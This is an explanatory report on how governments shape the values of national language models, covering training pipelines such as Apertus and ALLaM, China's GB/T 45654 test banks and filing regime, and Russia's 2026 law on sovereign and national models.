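# How National Language Models Encode State-Sanctioned Values

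## What national language models are and how they acquire values

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of writing and uses them to write text piece by piece. A national language model, also called a sovereign model, is one that a state owns, funds or formally backs, or that comes from a company the state treats as its champion. Many governments began investing in them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By June 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had tracked about 63 such projects outside the United States and China (*The Rise of Sovereign AI*).

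People ask these systems about contested topics, which are subjects on which governments or publics hold opposed positions, such as a territorial dispute or a leader's record. Any answer has to frame the topic in some way. Values or positions are state-sanctioned when a government requires, certifies, pays for or promotes them in a model's answers. The term covers both a censor's list of forbidden claims and a publicly funded charter for keeping a chatbot courteous and neutral.

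### Which models count

The term "sovereign" is vague. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), traces the vagueness to older disputes over internet and data sovereignty that never produced stable definitions. For inclusion, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires both a documented government instrument, such as a grant or contract, and a real contribution of money, computing time or institutional support, and it excludes pure regulation. This definition suits a study of industrial capacity but is too narrow for a study of values, because a regulator can change a model's answers without spending anything on the model. In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) include private firms over which a government has enough contractual, regulatory or strategic leverage to put national objectives first. Several of these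 researchers helped build the national models of Singapore and Switzerland.

Some public bodies build models themselves. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes Falcon. The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, made ALLaM, a family of Arabic and English models. In *ALLaM*, Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024) present the models as a way to support the cultural values of the Arabic-speaking world.

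In other cases, the state funds models that other organizations build. The Indian company Sarvam developed its largest model, which supports 22 Indian languages, under the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index*. Swiss public universities developed Apertus using a publicly funded supercomputer.

Mistral is a private champion in France. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a private initiative, but in November 2025 the French and German governments chose it and the software company SAP as partners for AI in public administration. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, are private Chinese firms and borderline cases under the definition. The state controls them mainly through licensing, because they need official approval, which includes tests of their chatbots'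 answers, to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

A single product can cross these boundaries, because the company that owns a service may not have trained the model underneath. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (Nacar, 2025) describes how Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, built its chat service on the state's own ALLaM 34B. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain presented a new Arabic model built by MiniMax, a Chinese developer.

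### From raw text to a finished answer

Apertus is a good worked example because its developers published their data, code and intermediate versions. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents these in detail.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes most of the computing power. Software splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model repeatedly predicts the next one. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The model picks up grammar and facts, along with whatever views of the world are common in its training text. Apertus was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the data in languages other than English.

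A choice of training text that looks technical can still determine whose writing the model learns from. Because Arabic text was scarce, the ALLaM team supplemented 270 billion tokens of original Arabic, much of it web pages, news and books, with another 270 billion machine-translated from English. Half of the Arabic therefore reflects what English-language writers chose to write about. A state can influence this stage by supplying text, paying for its collection or keeping some of it offline. For example, the developers of Malaysia's ILMU model seek out educational and government material, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*.

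Many governments avoid most of this expense by starting from a base model, an existing model that another developer builds on. They usually choose an open-weight one, whose parameters others can download, run and modify. Three of the first four ALLaM models were built by further training Llama 2, from the American company Meta. According to figures that Lu and colleagues collected, training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 6 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip), while Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of the same size with about 76,000. However, the original developer's choices stay in place, and open-weight developers rarely disclose all of them.

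A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Post-training teaches it how to answer and what to decline. In the supervised part of post-training, the model learns to imitate example answers. Apertus was trained on about four million of these, and 226 of them followed the Swiss AI Charter. The charter is a set of eleven principles that the project drew up from Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building.

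Preference training has more influence on a model's values. It scores several answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to produce the high-scoring ones. The Apertus team separated 72,698 ideologically controversial prompts from 380,537 ordinary ones. An off-the-shelf scoring model graded answers to the ordinary prompts. For the controversial ones, the team gave a language model the full charter and had it rate each answer's adherence from 1 to 9.

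The mathematics shows where the values enter. Let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this step. Let R(y) be its rank: the share of ten reference answers, written by the model itself, that score no higher. In its basic form the method pushes the new probability towards

p(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point and Z keeps the probabilities summing to one. The charter affects only R. A ministry could substitute a list of approved positions and leave the rest of the procedure alone.

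The choice of judge matters too. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese company's model, scored how well the answers fitted a Swiss charter. It was tested on answers that the team had deliberately made worse in steps. This is a fair check on whether the scores follow quality, but only weak evidence that Swiss readers would have scored the answers the same way.

Whoever runs the finished model can still steer it with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every conversation. The Apertus team recommends one that summarises the charter and instructs the model to use Swiss spelling in German, but anyone who downloads the model can delete this prompt.

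A service-level filter, by contrast, is software around the model that blocks or replaces inputs and outputs without changing the model. These layers are hard to tell apart from outside. Nacar ran 23 prompts five times each through Humain's closed chat service, but a test of that kind measures the service as a whole, so it cannot show whether a given reply came from the parameters, the system prompt or a filter. The same uncertainty applies to every refusal (an explicit statement that the model will not answer or help) and every deflection (a reply that withholds the help without saying so, for example by pointing to official channels).

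### Four levers

The most direct way for a state to influence a model's values is by law. A value requirement is a law, standard, certification rule or contract term that specifies which values a model's output must respect. When it is a law, it binds even companies that have never taken public money. Chinese and Vietnamese rules require chatbots from both foreign and domestic firms to follow the Communist Party line on sensitive topics, according to Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, whose writers also co-wrote Freedom House's report on internet freedom. Such a rule can set the result and let the company choose the method, which may be cleaning its data, retraining the model or only adding a filter.

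A government agency that owns a model and employs its developers can shape the model's values without publishing a rule. It can choose the training data, commission the example answers and rewrite the system prompt, and outsiders may never hear of it.

Governments usually have less direct control over a model's values when they fund or procure it. A grant may require only better language coverage, while a purchasing contract can specify how the model must behave. Swiss public money funded Apertus, but the project's own researchers developed its charter.

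The last way a government can influence a model is by controlling the text it learns from. A government that scripts newspapers, writes schoolbooks or removes web pages changes what is available to read in its language. Developers who train on that text inherit the changes, even in countries where the government has no legal power. This influence is imprecise, because official text is mixed with everything else in the training data.

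### Language, culture and official position

Advocates of national models often treat language, culture and values as one thing. The Bangkok Declaration, which delegates from over 100 countries adopted in February 2026, calls for models that reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values". But a model can reflect one of these without the others, as a question about a disputed territory shows.

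Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Russian, which country Crimea belongs to. Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, Ukraine claims it, and the UN General Assembly has called on states not to recognise the annexation. A model fluent in Russian will produce an idiomatic paragraph, but the content could be a translated English encyclopedia entry. A model with detailed information about the local culture and history could add that the Soviet authorities deported the Crimean Tatars in 1944 and transferred the peninsula from the Russian to the Ukrainian republic in 1954, and could explain why Russians, Ukrainians and Crimean Tatars tell that history differently. A model that repeats the Russian government's position will answer that Crimea is part of Russia. It could do so in clumsy Russian or in English, and with almost no information about the place.

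Fluency in a language does not seem to be enough for a model to share its speakers' opinions or know their customs. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) studied opinions by comparing Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with responses to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. More capable models came closer to public opinion in some languages, including Portuguese, but not consistently in others. *CultureScope* (2025) tested knowledge of Spanish and Chinese culture and found that performance depended on cultural knowledge and not on language knowledge alone.

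A chatbot can also contain local knowledge that conflicts with the official line. Just Security reports that in a November 2025 experiment by the research lab Gazzetta, DeepSeek's chatbot had more information about Chinese labour organising than ChatGPT or Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

State influence is still hard to spot. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) tested multilingual models on territorial disputes and found that they recalled information differently from one language to another. Those models are old now, but the likely cause is general and doesn't require a government order. Writers in different languages disagree about who owns what, and a model trained on all of them may give each reader the version common in that reader's language. An answer on Crimea that changes between Russian and Ukrainian is therefore weak evidence of state instruction. The same official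 wording in every language, including those whose writers mostly reject it, is stronger evidence of deliberate training or a filter.

### Why governments want them

Governments and their developers give several reasons for building such models. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, has argued that each goal calls for a different degree of domestic capability and control.

Of the reasons to build a national model, language coverage has the firmest technical basis. Llama 2 often split Arabic words into single characters, so the same text took more computation and filled more of the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The ALLaM team fixed this by adding Arabic tokens to the model's vocabulary. SEA-LION's developers found that many open base models had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The case for building a model is weaker where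 global companies already serve a language well, and Lu and colleagues accept that buying one can work with little effort in those cases.

Recent events have strengthened the desire for independence from foreign suppliers more than any other motive. Fear of being cut off is leading more countries to train models from scratch, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), even though all of these models lag far behind the best. A weaker model may be good enough. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and it does so better than one of Meta's Llama models. In early 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines banned Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, because it let users generate sexualised images of women and children without consent. Fulcrum draws a lesson about dependence from the bans, but xAI then added restrictions,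 so the episode also shows that governments can change a foreign product without owning a model. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* and found that much of what vendors sell as sovereignty changes the form of dependence without ending it.

One argument for national language models is that they would represent a country's culture. Bari and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on English could slowly and irreversibly alter regional identities, which is plausible, but they do not measure this effect. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest because it sells AI chips, tells governments that sovereign AI will codify their culture and history. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) is critical of this pitch. A harder problem is deciding who defines the national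 culture, since a ministry and a minority community may well disagree.

Governments rarely describe their political control of AI as political control. In June 2025, Russia and Belarus launched a joint plan for AI built on "fundamental and traditional values", language that both governments also use to justify restrictions on the internet. In Thailand, where the law punishes criticism of the monarchy, Just Security predicts that locally developed models will inherit the restrictions. Some control over content is a normal part of government. For example, a public-service chatbot should state the country's own law correctly, but general-purpose models can default to another country's law.

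Lu and colleagues argue that one benefit of ownership is that a state keeps its influence over how a model handles history and national identity. According to Just Security, governments could use that influence for censorship, including in democracies, but the danger is greatest where civil society has little means of holding the government to account.

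## How China turns its value rules into tests for models

One clause of a Chinese regulation sets out the duty to uphold official values. A national standard turns this clause into keyword counts, test questions and a permitted number of failures. Companies use the results to support the government filing they need before they can offer a chatbot to the public.

### From one clause to 31 risks

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, has the English text. The Measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering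 it to the mainland public.

Article 4 opens with the duty to uphold the core socialist values, the Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. The article does not explain how a chatbot would uphold a value such as friendliness. It then lists prohibited content, which includes inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, harming the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and fake and harmful information.

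An earlier draft from April 2023 was harsher. According to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*, it included fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and required results where the final text calls for effective measures. The final Article 4 uses "effective measures" in its paragraphs on discrimination and on transparency and accuracy, but it does not qualify the duty to uphold core socialist values in this way. Article 9 also makes providers legally responsible as producers of online content, so a company cannot treat its chatbot's answers as somebody else's speech.

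The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, makes these value rules testable. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). An appendix lists 31 types of risk in five groups, which follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 in order. Eight types are violations of core socialist values, and nine are forms of discrimination. Five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical or financial information.

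Only three of the eight types under core socialist values are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining national unity. Three others cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography, which developers in many countries also try to keep out of their products. The last two, false and harmful information and anything else the law prohibits, can be political or not depending on who judges. A good score under this heading is therefore hard to interpret, because it could come mostly from ordinary content moderation.

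### Checking the training data

The provider samples each data source before collecting from it, and samples the collected data afterwards. A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal and unhealthy information, the provider may not use the source. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 of the 31 risk types, all except the two about accuracy and helpfulness.

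This rule excludes whole websites. If an assessor judges that 6 percent of the articles on a foreign news site harm China's image, the provider can't use any of the site, including its sports and weather coverage.

The provider must also filter all the data it keeps, for example with keywords, human spot checks or classification models, which sort text into categories. Assessors then review at least 4,000 items of each medium, such as text or images, and expect at least 96 percent to be clean. They also run software over at least a tenth of the data and expect 98 percent of that to be clean. In a collection the size of Apertus's, 15 trillion tokens, the other 2 percent would be 300 billion tokens if the flawed items were of average length. Compliant data can therefore still contain a lot of forbidden text, which is one reason why the standard also regulates later training and requires tests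 of the finished model.

Providers that use foreign data must combine it with domestic data in a "reasonable" proportion, but the standard gives no number. CSET notes that the Chinese word used here for "foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, so much of the world's uncensored Chinese-language writing counts as foreign data. The standard's forerunner, a February 2024 technical document listed in the AGORA database as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), banned training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard does not include this ban, so on paper, text from a blocked website might qualify if it passes the sampling, although the Interim Measures still require data to have a lawful source.

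Two companion standards give more detail on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data (GB/T 45652) and on annotation, the work of labelling data and writing example answers for post-training (GB/T 45674). The main standard also contains some annotation rules, which separate examples that teach a model to do a task from examples that teach it to answer safely. Reviewers check only a sample of the task examples, but they must discard a whole batch if they find illegal or unhealthy content. Every safety example needs approval from at least one reviewer other than the person who labelled it.

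### Scoring the answers

The provider also builds a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries. Each of the eight risks relating to core socialist values needs at least 200 keywords, and each of the nine discrimination risks needs at least 100. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the provider chooses the other 7,500. It can use the keywords to filter training data, check the model's answers and screen what users type. It must update the library at least once a week.

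The next requirement is a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which the provider updates at least monthly. Each of the 17 risks under core socialist values and discrimination needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20:

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 850 + 280 = 1,130

Of these, 400 (8 × 50) fall under core socialist values. In a bank of the minimum size, the provider can put another 870 questions under any heading.

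Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They also test at least 1,000 with software. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks, and at least 90 percent must pass in each test. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company cannot pass by placing a strict filter around an otherwise unrestricted model.

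The 90 percent pass mark is less strict on politics than it looks, because it allows 100 bad answers in 1,000 and there is no separate minimum for each group of risks. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions and includes only the required 150 on the three plainly political risks. A draw of 1,000 will contain about 75 of them. A model could give a forbidden answer to all 75 and still pass with 92.5 percent, as long as its other answers were clean. Such a model is unlikely to reach the public, because a provider can include more political questions than required and regulators can use the same methods with their own questions.

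### What a model must refuse and what it must answer

The refusal tests are more demanding. Under the standard's main text, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy information, and answer all others. The provider writes one bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer.

The must-refuse bank needs at least 20 questions on each of the 17 core socialist values and discrimination risks, or 340 in all. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from the bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them, or 285 out of 300. The imaginary model above would fail this test. The three political risks account for at least 60 of the bank's 500 questions, so a draw of 300 would include about 36 of them. A model that answered all 36 would refuse only 88 percent of the draw, even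 if it refused every other question.

The must-answer bank covers thirteen topics with at least 20 questions on each, or at least 260 in all. Nine of the topics are about China: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", people the state honours for dying in its service. The other four are gender, age, occupation and health. Assessors again draw at least 300 questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them.

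Without the must-answer bank, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question that mentions the Party. A refusal contains no prohibited content, so a model that never discussed China would do very well on the risk test and perfectly on the must-refuse test. The must-answer bank means a model can also fail by refusing. A chatbot has to be able to describe the political system and tell the story of a revolutionary hero, and in the risk test it has to do so without harming the national image or defaming anyone's honour. Together, these tests push developers towards the official account of these subjects, but a model doesn't have to recite it, because a dry factual paragraph with no prohibited content would pass both tests.

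The hardest questions to classify could go in either bank. The army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 is part of China's history, which a model must be able to discuss, but a censor may treat any question about it as an attempt to harm the national image. The standard contains no sample questions, and each provider writes its own criteria for recognising the 31 risks. A cautious company can therefore put questions about the killings in the must-refuse bank and write its 20 history questions about the Tang dynasty instead.

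A company can also train its model to answer evasively. The standard doesn't define refusal, so an assessor could count a vague reply about China's development path as an answer, and that reply would contain nothing prohibited. Unhelpfulness counts as one of the 31 risks only for services with higher safety requirements. The rules give developers a reason to prefer evasive answers to open refusals, and a survey that counts only explicit refusals would miss these answers.

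As an exception, developers of specialised models may leave topics outside the model's field out of the must-answer bank, but they must then include those topics in the must-refuse bank. For example, if the developer of a medical chatbot leaves out Chinese history, the chatbot has to decline even harmless questions about it.

### Which parts bind

The Interim Measures are binding. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report the matter to the authorities. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors. Article 21 applies the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes, and the Measures set no fines of their own. Where those laws specify no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend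 the service.

The standard has a weaker legal status. The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended national standard, while mandatory ones have the prefix GB alone. The main text mostly lists things that providers "shall" do, but both appendices, which contain most of the numbers, are labeled "for reference".

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
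| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items per medium | At least 96% clean | Reference appendix |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | Reference appendix |
| Answers to risk questions, by hand and by software | 1,000 questions each | At least 90% clean | Pass mark in main text, sample size in appendix |
| Must-refuse questions | 300 | At least 95% refusals | Reference appendix |
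| Must-answer questions | 300 | At most 5% refusals | Reference appendix |

A few items are explicitly optional. For example, a company's rules for its safety annotators should cover all 31 risks, but the company can pass the assessment if they do not.

The 2024 document was stricter than the 2025 standard in some ways. It described its contents as mandatory for providers. It also included the keyword library and the question banks in its main text, which the 2025 standard moved to the reference appendix. Anyone building a service on another company's model had to use one that the developer had filed with the regulator, a rule the 2025 standard left out.

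These recommendations matter in practice largely because of the filing requirement. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The standard is aimed mainly at such services, and its introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation among its uses. A company could try to prove its model's safety in some other way, but it would have to persuade officials who already have a published standard to judge by.

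There are good reasons to doubt that officials apply the tests strictly. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China's AI industry. The 2024 document let providers assess themselves or hire a third party, and companies that write their own questions can make them easy. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The companies probably made the tests more workable, and they had a say in how hard the tests would be.

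### Filing with the regulator

Article 17 refers to filing algorithms, a procedure that predates chatbots. According to *A Full Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, rules in force since March 2022 already required filings and security assessments for recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. For generative AI, the CAC now keeps a register of whole services. Applications that only call a filed model through an interface follow a shorter procedure and register with the regulator's local branch. Both must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number.

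Companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex. Companies completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from about 37 a month in 2025.

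The register includes foreign companies. In November 2026, Apple completed a filing that extends its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *133 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in September and October* (2026). If a foreign service ignores the rules, Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which would cover blocking.

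The published totals cover only successful filings, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them. At a press conference in February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time to two months and that the city led the country with 216 filed models, as GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This suggests that officials, at least in Beijing, coach companies until they pass. This coaching could still change a model's answers, since a company might have to retrain its model before it passes.

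### Enforcement campaigns

After a service launches, the most visible enforcement comes through the CAC's "Clear and Bright" campaigns, each of which targets one kind of online behaviour. AI misuse was already a target in 2025, and The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) describes the campaign as annual. The 2026 campaign began on 30 April and had two phases.

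The first phase dealt with the duties described above, and its targets included missing filings, weak security review and unsafe training data, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). In July the regulator announced that it had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and software agents, and had removed over 6 million pieces of content and nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *First Phase of the Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026). In response, according to the same article, Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and Zhipu, another model developer, added checks for users who reverse the meaning of a request over several turns. In Zhejiang province, where Alibaba is based, the local regulator had companies retest their models frequently.

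The second phase turned to what people make with AI. Liu's *Second Phase of the Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026) reports that by early September, authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against some 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The published cases involve fake disaster scenes, celebrity impersonation, violent or vulgar videos and harm to children, and none is about a chatbot's political answer. The CAC also publicly enforced cultural values, as in the case of a group that had used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with altered characters and lurid plots. At the campaign's launch, the CAC had named distorted classics and low-grade "digital swill" with harmful values among its targets, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

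It is harder to tell how often the regulator punishes companies for political answers, because the totals do not separate missing filings from bad answers, or political content from pornography. The absence of published political cases could mean that models rarely produce forbidden answers after testing and filtering, or that the regulator handles such failures privately because publishing a case would repeat the forbidden claim.

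### Changes to the rules in 2026

The standard and the Interim Measures remained in place in 2026 while the CAC extended the system to new kinds of product. GMT8 Press reported in *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) that in April the CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI services that imitate human interaction. The rules took effect in July. By the end of October, the register listed one such service that had filed in the previous two months.

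Models that run on a phone have also begun to appear in the register. Seven such services completed filings in July and August, according to Yicai's *124 More Generative AI Services Complete Filing in July and August* (2026), and three more followed in September and October. A filter on the company's servers cannot check what a phone generates offline, so the standard requires a security module on the device. The module must review the model's output with tools such as a keyword library and keep safety logs. The phone must fetch new keywords when it connects to the internet, and the module must support uploading or exporting the logs.

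A larger change, still in draft, is the revision of the Internet Information Services Measures that the CAC published on 3 July 2026. The Measures date from 2000 and cover online services in general. Article 3 of the draft, in the CAC's *Notice Seeking Further Comment on the Revised Internet Information Services Measures* (2026), would make Party leadership and core socialist values guiding principles for every online information service. The draft also repeats the duty to carry out a security assessment for services that can influence public opinion. CCTV News' *New Draft Measures on Online AI and the Protection of Minors* (2026) notes that the Measures are an administrative regulation. They therefore rank above the departmental rules that now govern generative AI.

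The draft's separate section on AI covers the labelling of generated content and the response to major safety risks, and bans using algorithms to disrupt public opinion, according to Yicai's *CAC Again Seeks Comment on the Internet Information Services Measures* (2026). Article 10 would require online services to meet mandatory national standards. GB/T 45654 is only a recommended standard, so the draft would not by itself make the 31 risks or the question banks binding. The government would first have to reissue them as a mandatory standard or write them into a law. The public comment period closed on 2 August. China's planning agency is also speeding up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026).

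## Value requirements in Russia, the United States and other countries

China's value rules apply to every company that offers a chatbot to the mainland public. In Russia and the United States, such rules apply only to companies that seek certain benefits. A Russian developer will have to pass a values check to get an official status that brings state support, and an American company has to accept conditions on its model's answers to sell the model to a federal agency. Companies that want neither can leave their models as they are, although Russia's government will soon be able to put companies that do so at a disadvantage.

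### Russia's sovereign and national models

President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026. Its 13 articles leave most of the detail to the government. The law covers large foundation models, which it defines as programs with at least one billion parameters that can handle many tasks and serve as a basis for other software. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) counts ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat among them.

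A model can qualify for one of two statuses, sovereign or national. Russian law sets different conditions for each, though many writers use the words interchangeably. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists some conditions that apply to both. The developer must be a Russian company in which the state, a regional or local authority, or a Russian citizen without a second nationality controls more than half of the votes. It must process users' requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. It also needs confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

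For sovereign status, the developer must carry out every stage of the work itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. National status is easier to get because the developer can build on foreign components with an open-source licence, though it must control the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure and adjustable parameters. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's briefing, gives Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of models that Russian businesses already build on.

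Few Russian models could qualify as sovereign. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested five leading Russian models and concluded that four were built on Qwen. The exception was GigaChat, from the state-run bank Sber. Most applicants will therefore probably seek national status, and Russia will certify the values of models that a Chinese company first trained.

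Either status entitles a developer to state support, which may include money, property and loan guarantees. Developers of these models may also train on copyrighted works without the owner's consent, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is freely accessible. Draft rules that the Ministry of Digital Development published in November 2026 would add access to government data, except personal data and legally protected secrets, according to Life.ru's *Ministry of Digital Development Sets Requirements for AI Models* (2026). The ministry helps fund Life.ru.

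The law doesn't ban foreign models, but it lets the government specify cases in which only sovereign or national models may be used. The explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as government information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list may be broader. This power could make the voluntary values check compulsory in practice. If the government reserved school software for sovereign or national models, for example, a developer would have to pass the check before selling a model to schools.

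The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on the two statuses and the power to reserve uses take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems that already use another large model on that date may keep using it until 1 September 2032, even in a reserved sector, as long as they process and store their data in Russia. This excludes agencies that run a foreign model on servers abroad.

### What the March draft would have required

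The ministry's first version of the bill, published on 18 March 2026, would have regulated the whole AI market. *Ministry of Digital Development Presents a Bill on Regulating AI* (Maximenko and Polevaya, 2026) describes a register of "trusted models", the only models that government information systems and important state-owned infrastructure could have used. To enter the register, a model would have needed security clearance from two agencies, one of them the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The draft would also have required labels on AI-generated content and allowed the state to ban or restrict cross-border AI technologies.

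Two of its provisions directly concerned values. The first would have required owners of AI services to build in mechanisms that limit the creation of material contrary to Russian law, a duty similar to China's. The second would have required sovereign and national models to be trained on datasets compiled in Russia by Russian citizens and companies. This would have excluded any model built on Qwen and influenced values at the pretraining stage. The adopted law lets national models use foreign components and relies on checking the finished model.

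Parliament dropped the trusted-model register, the liability provisions and the restrictions on cross-border AI, and made labelling optional for users. Denuo attributes the changes to criticism from the presidential council on civil legislation, whose experts found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. This criticism explains well why parliament dropped the liability and copyright provisions, but it is a weaker explanation for the removal of the cross-border restrictions, which had little to do with the Civil Code or copyright.

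Not everyone in the industry wanted a lighter law. Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the software company InfoWatch and a prominent lobbyist for Russian IT, attacked the bill for ignoring security and citizens' rights. According to bne IntelliNews, she also said that it gave the government too much authority and would cement the monopoly of two developers, Sberbank and Yandex.

The requirement to respect traditional values remained through all of these changes. The March draft had already required the government to appoint a body to assess models against "value criteria", and the adopted law kept the assessment but limited it to models for which a status is sought.

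### How Russia plans to check a model's values

The government had not issued the confirmation procedure by the start of December 2026, but a draft was open for public comment. TV Rain's *Ministry Draws Up Rules for Checking AI Models Against Traditional Values* (2026) gives its main points. The Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models with money from the federal budget. A developer would have to disclose its model's architecture and number of parameters, show that its servers are in Russia, and give the institute unlimited access to the model's API. The institute would score the model's answers using test tasks and reference data, with help from specialised evaluator models. The procedure would take effect on 1 March 2027, the same day as the statuses.

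Companies had expected to be able to use independent testing laboratories instead of depending on one appointed organisation. Officials and businesses had agreed on this in August, according to CNews' *Russian AI Will Be Checked for Spirituality and Morality* (2026), which drew on the newspaper Vedomosti. A single state institute prevents developers from choosing a lenient laboratory, but it also lets one group of officials and researchers decide how to interpret a vague list of values.

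A Russian presidential decree of November 2022 gives a vague list of 17 traditional values, including patriotism, service to the Fatherland, a strong family, mercy, collectivism, historical memory, human rights and "the priority of the spiritual over the material". An examiner could test historical memory with questions about the Second World War that have an approved answer, but it is much harder to specify which answers would fail a test of mercy. China's standard addresses a similar problem by listing prohibited content that assessors can look for, which mainly penalizes departures from the official position. The Russian draft provides for reference data that will presumably contain model answers, and a test of this kind can reward agreement with the official position.

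In August, Yandex presented the government with a concept for a national dataset to test AI systems against spiritual and moral values, according to CNews' *Yandex Is Creating a Test of AI's Spiritual and Moral Values* (2026). The company may therefore help write the questions for a test that its own models may have to undergo, much as Chinese developers helped draft their country's standard.

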